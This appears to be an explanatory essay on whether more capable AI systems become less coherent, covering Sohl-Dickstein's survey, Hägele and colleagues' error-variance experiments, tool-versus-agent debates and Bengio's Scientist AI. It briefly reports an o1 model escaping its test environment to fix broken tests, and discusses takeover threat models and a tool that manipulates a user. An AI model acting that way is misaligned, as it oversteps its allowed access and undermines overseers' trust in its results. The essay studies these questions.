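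Sohl-Dickstein gives two reasons why AI models aren't made coherent by training, even though developers usually train them on a well-defined objective. First, people use the trained model for things the objective never covered, such as planning a holiday with a system trained to predict text. Second, in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, the objective usually isn't fixed even during training. The model often learns from data that earlier versions of itself produced, and several models may be changing at once, such as one that chooses actions and another that estimates how good they are. This process isn't guaranteed to find the best way to do anything. Evolution can fail similarly: peacocks with bigger tails attract more mates, so the tails grow, even though they make the species less fit.

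Hägele and colleagues gave the complexity argument a mathematical form in 2026. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A language model is one, because each word it produces becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. An optimiser is a dynamical system that moves towards the lowest value of some fixed quantity, called a loss. They observe that optimisers of a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems, which means that a system picked at random would have zero chance of being an optimiser, just as a dart has zero chance of hitting one exact point on a board.

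In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. For example, if each dimension is divided into ten positions and the system must move the right way from every resulting cell, two dimensions give 100 requirements and ten give ten billion. Larger models can be in more states and take more actions, so in the paper they expect the difficulty to grow with model size.

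RobertM answered by quoting a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, and so do systems that can do arithmetic, yet language models do both. Developers use training to search for useful systems rather than picking them at random, so the share of all possible systems that are optimisers is very weak evidence of what they will find.

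This reply seems decisive against the claim that optimisers are unlikely because they are rare. The ten billion requirements are also less daunting than they look, because a system that has learned the single rule "move towards the target" meets them all at once. The share of optimisers is zero only if they must optimise exactly, just as a point on a dartboard has no area but a small circle around it does. A system that optimises only approximately could still pursue a goal for years.

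Hägele and colleagues also make the more modest claim that nobody should expect AI systems to act as optimisers unless developers put considerable effort into making them do so. RobertM thinks this might be trivially true, but points out that developers are making that effort, because they want systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods.

Another argument in the paper does not depend on how rare optimisers are. Small random errors tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions cannot be undone. This is a good reason to expect incoherence in systems that cannot correct themselves. But Soares used the same fact to argue in the other direction, since a system that reliably finishes long projects must have some way of recovering from its errors.

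### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein did his doctorate in computational neuroscience. By his account, clever theories of the brain contradicted one another for years in that field because experiments recorded too few neurons to refute any of them. He feared that debates about AI risk were in a similar state, and he wanted evidence as well as arguments. There was no agreed way to measure intelligence or coherence, so he decided to collect human judgements of both.

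Four volunteers each drew up a list: well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters then ranked all 60 listed entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also listed the organisms, so 14 people took part. Hägele and colleagues, who reprint the survey, give the number as 15, presumably because they counted that person twice.

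The intelligence raters answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" The instructions said the question was "about capability" and "explicitly not about competence", and that raters should, as far as possible, "not consider how effective the entity is at utilizing its intelligence".

Sohl-Dickstein asked the coherence raters a single question, phrased in several ways to make it less ambiguous. The phrasings included how well the entity's behaviour could "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it aligned "with a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Raters were to judge machine-learning models by how they behave in use, not during training.

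To avoid leading the raters, Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis and shuffled the list for each of them, and no rater ranked both properties. The raters were all people he knew who had a PhD or were working towards one. All had done research in neuroscience or machine learning, most in both.

Sohl-Dickstein averaged the ranks. Living creatures ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and the same was true among organisations and among machine-learning models. The relationship differed between the three groups, however. At the same rated intelligence, the models were ranked as far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, because animals keep extra intelligence only if they use it to survive and reproduce. He trusted comparisons between groups less than comparisons within them. At least one rater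 had ranked every organisation above every individual human for intelligence because organisations are made of humans.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, even when comparing very different things, but they disagreed wildly about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the trend was larger than the standard errors of the averages, so he didn't think the disagreement had produced it by chance. But small standard errors don't show that the raters were answering the same question. If three raters judge how simple an entity is and three judge how often it defeats itself, their average can be precise without measuring either property. Sohl-Dickstein himself wrote that the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the coherence question measured.

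He called the survey a pilot experiment, suggestive and not definitive, because it pooled the subjective judgements of a few people with similar backgrounds. He also thought that raters might mistake purposes they did not understand for a lack of purpose. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand less of what crows do. Intelligent entities might also become more effective even as they become less coherent, if their abilities grow fast enough.

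His proposals for a better study show how hard coherence is to measure. He suggested finding the resource that limits an animal or organisation, such as food, time or money, and measuring how much of it goes to activities that do not directly serve survival and reproduction, or the organisation's mission. If a charity spends 30% of its working hours raising money, a researcher will count those hours as incoherent only if they consider fundraising separate from the mission. Play and courtship displays raise the same problem in animals. For AI models, he suggested testing whether performance changes when the experimenter slightly alters the task or the random seed.

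Hägele and colleagues later reported the survey alongside their own experiments on how much models' errors vary between repeated attempts. They reversed the coherence ranks and labelled the result "error-incoherence", the name of their experimental measure. But the raters had given general impressions of how entities such as crows and companies behave, without observing repeated attempts at the same task, so the survey cannot independently confirm a finding about variation between attempts. RobertM called it "unserious" to include the survey as a separate line of evidence.

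### What the raters may have been judging

A rater who took the phrasing about a utility function literally would have to rank all 60 entities equal, because any complete history of behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's twitching agent shows. Raters probably ranked the entities by how simple a function could describe their behaviour. A ball rolling downhill would rank very high by that standard, because it behaves as if it were minimising its potential energy, and so would an oak tree. One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay imagined putting an oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat might learn to pull the lever, but the oak would not, although its behaviour is easier to describe than the rat's.

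Simple things can also look coherent because people picture them in the places where they work. A thermostat on an ordinary wall keeps a room warm, but if a lamp underneath heats it, it will leave the heating off while the rest of the house freezes. A person who noticed the cold would move the lamp. A rater who pictures the thermostat on its usual wall credits it with pursuing a goal, even though a trivial change would end that behavior without any sign of conflict.

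Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, had already argued that intelligent things will look inconsistent to observers who can't follow what they are doing. Frosini, a mathematician, worked with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. In this account, an entity is contradictory if an observer sees it start twice from the same state and behave differently. Its intelligence is its ability to survive changes in its surroundings by adapting to them. As the changes and adaptations become more complex, a limited observer stops noticing them and sees only the entity behaving differently for no apparent reason. Similarly, someone who changes their mind seems contradictory only to people who don't know why.

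Frosini concludes from these definitions and some further assumptions that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory. This conclusion supports the objection to the survey, although it sounds like the hot mess theory, because the contradiction depends on what the observer can detect. Frosini also holds that it makes no sense to speak of contradiction apart from an observer. That is harder to accept where danger is concerned, because a machine whose actions lead to the seizure of a power station controls the station whether or not an observer understood the plan.

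Raters may also have judged capable things less coherent because they do more varied things. One reader suggested that intelligent entities operate in more environments, and that raters mistake the resulting variety for incoherence. Another replied that simple things are often found in more environments than intelligent ones. Amoebas live wherever people do, and thermostats operate on space probes and in the deep sea. This second reader saw the difference as a person's ability to do far more things than an amoeba in the same environment.

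Having more options could affect the ratings in two ways. First, a person who cooks, votes and repairs bicycles may look scattered while serving a consistent set of goals, in which case the rater is wrong. Second, more options make it harder to choose well. Someone who runs the heater on a cold day with the window open is wasting fuel by their own standards. A thermostat in the same room wastes just as much, but nobody blames it, because it can't close windows. If failures to use an ability become more common as abilities multiply, the raters noticed something real, and the theory is right about relative coherence.

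Selection could have produced the trend among organisations even if intelligence and coherence are unrelated. Suppose organisations score 1, 2 or 3 on each property, every combination is equally common, and an organisation becomes famous only if its scores add up to at least 4. Famous organisations with an intelligence of 1 all have a coherence of 3. Those with an intelligence of 2 have an average coherence of 2.5, and those with an intelligence of 3 have an average of 2. A survey of famous organisations would show that the more intelligent ones are less coherent on average, even though the two properties are unrelated among organisations in general.

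Sohl-Dickstein's instructions asked for well-known people and machine-learning models. They asked for "diverse" institutions rather than famous ones, but people listing institutions from memory will mostly think of names they have often heard. The volunteer who listed people was also uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid, so that list included only people of average intelligence or above. Selection is a less convincing explanation for the animals, because people can think of an animal such as an ant whether or not it is clever or single-minded.

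The three phrasings of the coherence question can give different answers for the same entity. The behaviour of an established company that sells software, runs warehouses and makes films is poorly described by a single fixed utility function. The company could still have a self-consistent set of goals, if each business makes money for the same shareholders. Whether it undermines itself depends on other things, such as whether its divisions sabotage each other's products. Requiring the function to be fixed also lowers the rating of anything that learns what it values over time, even if it never works against itself. One commenter suspected that the wording favoured things with one simple aim. If so, much of the result may only show that intelligent entities can pursue more complicated goals, which is unsurprising.

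These objections make the survey much weaker evidence for the theory, but they do not show that the theory is false. A badly worded question can get the right answer by luck, and a relationship that selection could have produced may also exist without it. Hänni thinks the raters were judging something meaningful, roughly how well an entity's parts work together, and probably agrees with most of their rankings.

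### Objections to the theory itself

Whether smarter systems are less coherent depends partly on what counts as intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein told his raters to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. One reader preferred to measure how well an entity gets more of what it wants in the world. Self-sabotage lowers an entity's score on that measure, so the score partly reflects coherence, and the theory loses most of its plausibility.

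Another commenter under RobertM's critique described how the theory could be true of intelligence in the narrower sense. Developers might improve a system at everything except breaking new problems down into ones it can already solve. The system could then outperform most people at most tasks and still be hopeless at any long project that required a new approach. The commenter thought such a system possible but irrelevant, because the AI industry is trying to build systems that can do those projects. This objection is more damaging than the ones about the survey. It doesn't count against the theory for systems that answer questions within familiar fields, but it gives a good reason to doubt the theory for the systems that worry people most.

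The theory also fails if coherence means absolute coherence, since a human can organise far more towards a single end than a nematode can. It is much more plausible for relative coherence, because a nematode has few parts that could work against each other.

Sohl-Dickstein's reassuring conclusion also assumes that systems with low coherence pose little danger. RobertM thinks the writer Gwern sufficiently refuted this assumption by commenting that people destroy amoebas all the time without being more coherent than amoebas. Gwern's objection would apply even if every increase in intelligence made a system less coherent, so it doesn't count against the theory itself.

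Even if the trend holds for animals, companies and the models of 2023, it may not continue. Sohl-Dickstein thought that a sufficiently intelligent entity might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, and that people may already do this when they set up organisations with a mission. One reader expected this to be easier for an AI system than for people, because engineers design such systems to be changed, while people have to work with the brains and hormones they evolved. Sohl-Dickstein proposed watching for intelligence and coherence to start rising together in AI systems. He would take that as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become more likely.

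## The view that goal pursuit can be built separately from intelligence

Sohl-Dickstein and his critics disagree about whether coherence falls or rises with intelligence, but both sides expect some trend. Other writers think that steady goal pursuit, which is coherence in the general sense, is a separate feature from intelligence, so developers could choose to build a very intelligent system without it. Defenders of this view have to show that such a system is possible and would be useful enough for people to choose it over one with goals, but they don't have to show that intelligent systems usually lack goals.

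### Narrow engines and base models

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead. After each move by its opponent, AlphaZero searches again for a way to win from the new position. Few systems pursue a goal more persistently, but the goal concerns only the board. AlphaZero has no representation of its power supply or of the person it is playing, so its search can't include plans that involve either.

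A short deadline can limit a goal in a similar way, even for an agent that understands the wider world. Grace gives the example of a chess player who mainly wants to win the current game before the clock runs out. Such a player has no reason to stop and build up resources for better chess later, and seizing power would take too long to help with the current game.

Base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, can have intelligence without a persistent goal. A base model can continue a half-finished detective story with the murderer's plan and then the detective's, and it can also continue a half-finished proof. To predict what a character will write next, the model needs some grasp of what that character wants, but no single aim has to carry over from the murderer to the detective to the mathematician writing the proof.

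This is good evidence that broad ability doesn't require one steady goal, but weaker evidence that a general predictor is free of goal-directed behaviour. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later updated), Gwern writes that some dangers of passive systems seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only on a fixed collection of text, could imitate agents. If someone acts on what the imitated agent writes, it matters little that the model would have imitated a different agent under another prompt. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) likewise worry that models trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

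### Tools, services and the Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's output, as to any behaviour, but argued that nothing in the program tries to maximise that function, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

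Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in most existing software, and he expected this to remain true of general AI. He thought a general system in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

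Displaying a result is also an action, however, and it affects the reader. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a thread under Karnofsky's essay, describes a machine that has to find the cheapest way to eliminate a patient's disease. It writes a report so terrifying that the patient kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. One participant answered that this machine is an agent because it chooses its words for their effect, whereas a true tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. He admitted that the more exactly he specified the distinction, the less confident he was that almost all powerful AI systems of the near future would be tools.

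Even an honest tool might recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tool that must find the best plan within its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better than any employee at carrying out the plan. The post concludes that the best plan may be for the tool to act as an agent. The owner can refuse, but would be rejecting the plan that the tool rated highest.

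In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed instead that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a chip. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection can keep improving without any part of it having an aim that outlasts its task. As Gwern summarises it, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but expects narrow tools to win economically anyway. In a later passage, quoted in the LessWrong comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler wrote that he assumed the importance of concerns about the dangers of agents and was not debating it.

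The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to separate goal pursuit from intelligence through training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. It could help with research, including on how to build more intelligent AI safely. It could also estimate the harm that another AI's proposed action would cause and block the action if the risk is too high. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop the design, describes agency as depending on the means to act, goal-directedness and intelligence. Each comes in degrees, and the plan is to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

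The core of the Scientist AI is a predictor that gives probabilities for statements about the world. Before training, a process called contextualisation rewrites each claim in the data as a statement that someone made it. If a web page contains the sentence "The Earth is flat", the predictor receives the fact that a certain author wrote this. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat, while explaining why people wrote what they did. It can therefore learn from people's claims and expressions of desire without learning to repeat them as its own.

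The training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Suppose a system forecasts which banks will fail, and a forecast of failure frightens customers into withdrawing their money. If developers reward the system whenever its published forecasts come true, they may select a system that causes failures. The Scientist AI's training uses only a fixed set of data, so it doesn't reward the predictor for causing a failure. Developers may add later events to the data for a new predictor, but may not use them to choose between versions of the current one.

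Bengio and colleagues support the design with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among predictors with similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in the training signal favours predictors that do this.

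Training can find very rare things, so rarity alone proves little, as the dispute over Hägele and colleagues' measure-zero argument showed. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by including C, but they have not measured C, and their conclusion depends heavily on it. They propose a test that takes predictors with similar error and checks whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, also reveal which predictors give dangerous answers. They also acknowledge that R could be much larger than expected if dangerous mistakes barely affect the training error.

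So far, the project consists mostly of an organisation and a theory. LawZero launched in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its 2026 safety paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor, although LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current direction of research. In his introduction to an interview with Bengio, Wiblin (2026) reports Bengio's belief that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He also reports critics' reply that the method may be less sound in practice, and may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast.

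### Weak goal pursuit

Grace's pseudo-agents, which push towards a goal without maximising a utility function, suggest another option, in which a developer could give a system some goal pursuit but not very much. She describes a range that starts with a thermostat and continues through one that also controls the windows. A system far along the range keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. All three push towards the same temperature, but only the last is alarming.

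Her example of a weak pseudo-agent is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of IF-THEN rules. One rule might be "if body is in hallway, move North", and another might make the machine raise its hands if it is in the kitchen and they are by its legs. Together the rules assign a movement to every situation, and a designer could choose them so that the house reliably ends up tidy.

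The machine never compares possible ways of tidying, so it won't discover a strange new one, and it may fail in an unfamiliar house. Grace also sees no pressure on it to become more coherent. None of its rules makes it examine its own behaviour, so it would never detect an inconsistency. She thinks a similar machine could run someone's social media accounts.

Demand for such machines depends on what goal pursuit adds. A system without goals can do much of the same intellectual work, but a person has to work out what the objective requires and ask for each piece. Goal pursuit automates that planning, and a utility maximiser automates more of it than a weak pseudo-agent does. But if maximisers do great damage whenever their goal is slightly wrong, their owners should also experience smaller versions of the same problem. Grace therefore expects buyers to prefer a level of goal pursuit whose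 side effects are still worth tolerating. She adds that this level will probably be higher than is good for society, because some of the side effects harm other people.

If Grace is right, an AI system that runs Walmart might forecast sales and make clever plans but never consider taking over the world to raise profits, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. The tidying machine example isn't enough to show this. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a house allow more than a billion combinations, so nobody could write a rule for each. A neural network can learn responses that extend to combinations it has never seen, and Grace guessed in 2022 that existing systems were more like her reflex machine than like maximisers. But running a large company requires responding well to situations that differ much more from the training data.

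### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern thinks that people will abandon tools for agents, partly because agents do more of what customers want. People ask for directions, for example, because they want to get somewhere. Keeping a person in charge of each action also slows the system down. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading system takes to reach a decision, even infinitely fast software would only double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing them grows.

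Removing the person can also reduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", where humans compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among moves suggested by several programs. According to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games from around 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

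Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Bengio, who wants to build an alternative to agents, told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". This pressure is a serious problem for Karnofsky's proposal, though it doesn't show that a general tool is impossible or less intelligent than an agent.

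Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. An agent can restrict itself to answering questions, so given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool. It will often do better, because learning and thinking involve choices. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to examine and how long to keep computing. During training, a system can choose which examples to study and which new data to request. Other systems can choose the network's design or run experiments in the outside world. Gwern argues that in each case, a system that learns to choose well will beat one that follows a fixed procedure.

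Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at one of a thousand possible doses. A researcher who tests doses at random may need many hundreds of tests to find the exact threshold, while one who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about ten. Gwern cites theoretical results that show similar reductions on simple problems for active learning, in which a system chooses its own training examples.

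Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A record of random robot-arm movements will contain hardly any successful grips, so a system that only studies the record has almost nothing to learn from. An agent can try its best movement, see how close it came and try again. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, reached the level of a professional by learning to predict the moves of human Go players. It then became better than any human by playing against itself.

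Many of these choices have little to do with the kind of agency that worries people. A program that decides which corner of a photograph to examine needs no goal beyond classifying the photograph. Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. There are many layers between them, and a system can do more as it models and controls more of them. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it describes, because drivers follow its directions. The boundary is not sharp, but a system that controls its own attention won't necessarily go on to control the world outside it.

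Bengio and colleagues try to separate choices that improve prediction from choices that steer the world. The Scientist AI may search a database or run a simulation if this reduces its error on the current question. Any learned part that chooses such actions must be scored on whether predictions improve, not on the effects of those predictions. This gives the system much of what Gwern says it needs. They also concede that training the predictor by letting it act in the world and giving it feedback on what its actions achieved would bring back the selection for steering that the design is meant to exclude.

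AlphaGo surpassed human players through that kind of training, although it was harmless on a Go board. The disagreement is therefore about how much ability a system loses if its developer refuses to reward it for results in the world. GPT-3 was trained only to predict a fixed body of text, and its range of abilities suggests that the loss is smaller than a reader of Gwern's 2016 examples would have guessed. For tasks such as gripping objects, the loss may be very large.

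*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not engineers want this. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems as well as to predict text, so the example supports the claim that such training encourages initiative. It is also consistent with Bengio's view that this kind of training is the source of the trouble.

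### From predictor to agent

Software called a scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent without further training, by giving it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened, and the model predicts what a competent assistant would do next. The scaffold carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again. Soares's readers had this arrangement in mind, with the goal in the request and not in the model.

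A developer who leaves goals out of a model therefore can't keep them out of the products that other people build with it. Drexler's services have the same weakness, since a customer can connect them in a loop and give the loop a goal. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as tools don't threaten human existence directly but would give later agents a head start, because much of the planning ability would already exist. The post also considers whether people should speed up work on agents so that agents arrive before this ability grows too large.

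A scaffold also has a safety advantage, because people can read and change the goal it contains. Bengio and colleagues rely on this in their design, which keeps any agency in code that people can audit and uses the predictor to check proposed actions for harm. This works only if the predictor has no hidden aims and the scaffold's owner wants the checks, since nothing in the predictor stops an owner from leaving them out.

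In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is met. This lets them avoid the question of where a goal is located. If an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, the argument applies to the AI and the people together.

### Whether hard problems require planning

Jenner and Treutlein's answer to Grace depends on how hard the objective is. They accept that a system could drive a car, or do other things of similar difficulty, without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't, such as preventing every disease, must almost by definition find new ways to do it, which Grace's tidying machine can't do. Many of the ways a better system might find will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. This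 resembles Soares's argument about long tasks, but it relies on the objective being new and difficult, not on how long it takes.

They also expect people to keep choosing harder objectives. An AI system might place political advertisements well enough to win an election without doing anything drastic. Once both parties have such a system, each has to beat an opponent who is also using one, which is harder. In many competitive settings, buyers who would have been content with weak goal pursuit may find that it no longer works.

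Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that people mostly won't build systems they know to be harmful. But her argument about side effects depends on those effects appearing early, while they are small enough to learn from. If a method of controlling AI works well up to some level of ability and then fails suddenly, buyers will have had no reason to hold back. They think a central point of disagreement is whether trial and error will keep working for long enough. They also think systems that reach hard objectives without dangerous side effects should be possible, but that nobody yet knows how to build them.

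This answer is convincing against using reflex machines to do very hard things. It is less convincing against Karnofsky's tool, which would also search for new routes but would then display the best one and stop. That tool could still be dangerous, because a person may not recognise a manipulative or harmful step in a plan they couldn't have devised. Gwern reports a related warning from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, that a tool's summary might leave out the drawback its users care about. Users will also check less carefully as the tool builds a record of being right.

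### Whether agentic skill varies separately

If developers can separate goal pursuit from intelligence, some existing models might have high general ability but little skill at acting, or the reverse. Benchmark scores test this only indirectly, because they measure how well a model completes assigned tasks, such as operating a computer, and not whether it has aims of its own. Detecting such aims requires separate tests of goal-directedness, which researchers have since devised.

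*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, looked for patterns in models' scores on many benchmarks. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that explains the most of what is left, and so on. The largest component explained about half of the variation. All its listed weights were positive and similar in size, so a model that did well on science questions usually did well on programming too.

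The next component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to several tests of agentic tasks, including office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and suggested that Anthropic had deliberately focused on agentic programming, without an equal gain in advanced mathematics. The result shows that models of similar general ability can be relatively stronger or weaker at agentic tasks. It doesn't show that agentic skill is independent of general ability, because the method forces the components to be uncorrelated.

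Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower it. In a "contingent" world, abilities are many and unrelated, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, where a company could choose to leave agentic skill undeveloped.

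Other analyses also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories. Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, even if the abilities being tested are unrelated.

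The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

Comparisons of individual models show more separation. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar scores on ordinary mathematics tests but differ substantially in the skills needed to work through mathematics as an agent. GLM-4.7 does very well on the ordinary tests but poorly on core agentic skills. The paper suggests that specialised training in mathematics may somewhat reduce agentic ability.

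*APTBench* (2025) compared the general scores of base models with the agentic scores of the same models after further training, and found that the general scores were poor predictors of the agentic ones. Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but many other models beat it on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. However, most of the general scores fell between 80 and 90, and any relationship is hard to see in such a narrow range. A few models did well on every agentic benchmark, which fits the idea of a distinct agentic skill but could also reflect better training after the base stage.

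*PACE* (2026) argues the opposite, that cheap tests in which the model takes no actions should in principle predict agentic scores, because both draw on abilities such as planning, writing code and checking results. To test how far this kind of prediction works, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, measured the basic abilities of fifteen model services and used them to predict how well each would carry out particular operations in τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents. The predictions were only partly successful. Models with similar basic abilities could differ substantially in execution, and the differences persisted across separate subsets of the tasks, so they were not just noise.

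## What repeated-sampling experiments show about AI errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Sohl-Dickstein's theory on AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out in January 2026 and appeared that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their experiments, coherence means only that the errors agree across repeated attempts at the same task. They reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal should make consistent errors, while the accident-prone machine of Sohl-Dickstein's theory should make errors that vary between attempts.

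### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose someone who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale four times, and it reads 72, 74, 72 and 74. The average reading is 73, so the scale has a bias of 3 kg. Each reading is also 1 kg away from that average, which gives a variance (the average squared distance from the average reading) of 1. Measured from the true weight, the average squared error is (4 + 16 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 10. This equals the squared bias plus the variance:

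error = bias² + variance = 9 + 1 = 10.

Error-incoherence is the part of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error = 1 / 10.

A value of 0 means that every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and a value of 1 means that the attempts are right on average and all the error comes from variation between them.

### What the measure does with success rates

Many AI tasks have only two outcomes, a pass or a fail. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose a model passes a test in a fraction q of its attempts. The target is 1, so a pass adds nothing to the squared error and a fail adds 1. The parts are then:

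- error = 1 − q
- bias² = (1 − q)², because the average outcome is q
- variance = q(1 − q)

For a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals the success rate, q. It is 0.9 for a test that the model passes nine times in ten and 0.1 for one that it passes once in ten.

This arithmetic is not part of the paper's analysis, but it fits the paper's measure for coding tasks, which counts how many unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) each attempt passes. With several tests, the total variance divided by the total error is an average of the success rates, weighted by how often the model fails each test. If a model passes three tests 90%, 50% and 0% of the time, its total error is 1.6 and its total variance is 0.34, so its error-incoherence is 0.21. If a new version passes the third test half the time, the total error falls to 1.1 but error-incoherence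 rises to 0.54. The new version is better at programming, and its aims need not have changed.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a measure based on KL divergence, which compares probability distributions. Its error depends on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and it averages attempts by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out how this behaves when each attempt simply names one option. The named option gets a probability close to 1 and the others about one in a trillion, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. After the multiplication, nearly all of the average prediction sits on the most common answer. If g is the share of attempts that are correct and m is the share that give the most common answer, then approximately

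error = (1 − g)L, bias² = (m − g)L, variance = (1 − m)L,

where L is a constant of about 27.6. If the most common answer is correct, m equals g, the bias vanishes and error-incoherence is about 1, however rarely the model errs. Otherwise it is (1 − m)/(1 − g). On a question with two options, the two measures compare as follows.

| Correct attempts | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, KL (approximate) |
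|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Graham and colleagues also ran the original paper's code on invented answers to a three-option question. A model that is right in eight of nine attempts scores 1.000, while one that spreads its nine answers evenly over the three options scores 0.940. A higher score means less coherence, so by this measure the random guesser is slightly more coherent than the reliable model. The formulas don't exactly describe the main results for the leading models, because those models gave a probability for every option instead of naming one. Hägele and colleagues report that the trends look much the same in both formats and with a squared-error measure.

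Neither measure shows whether the wrong attempts resemble one another. If a model answers correctly six times and gives the same wrong answer three times, the KL measure is still about 1. For the same reason, a system that takes the same unsanctioned action in a minority of its runs would count as highly incoherent.

### Longer attempts

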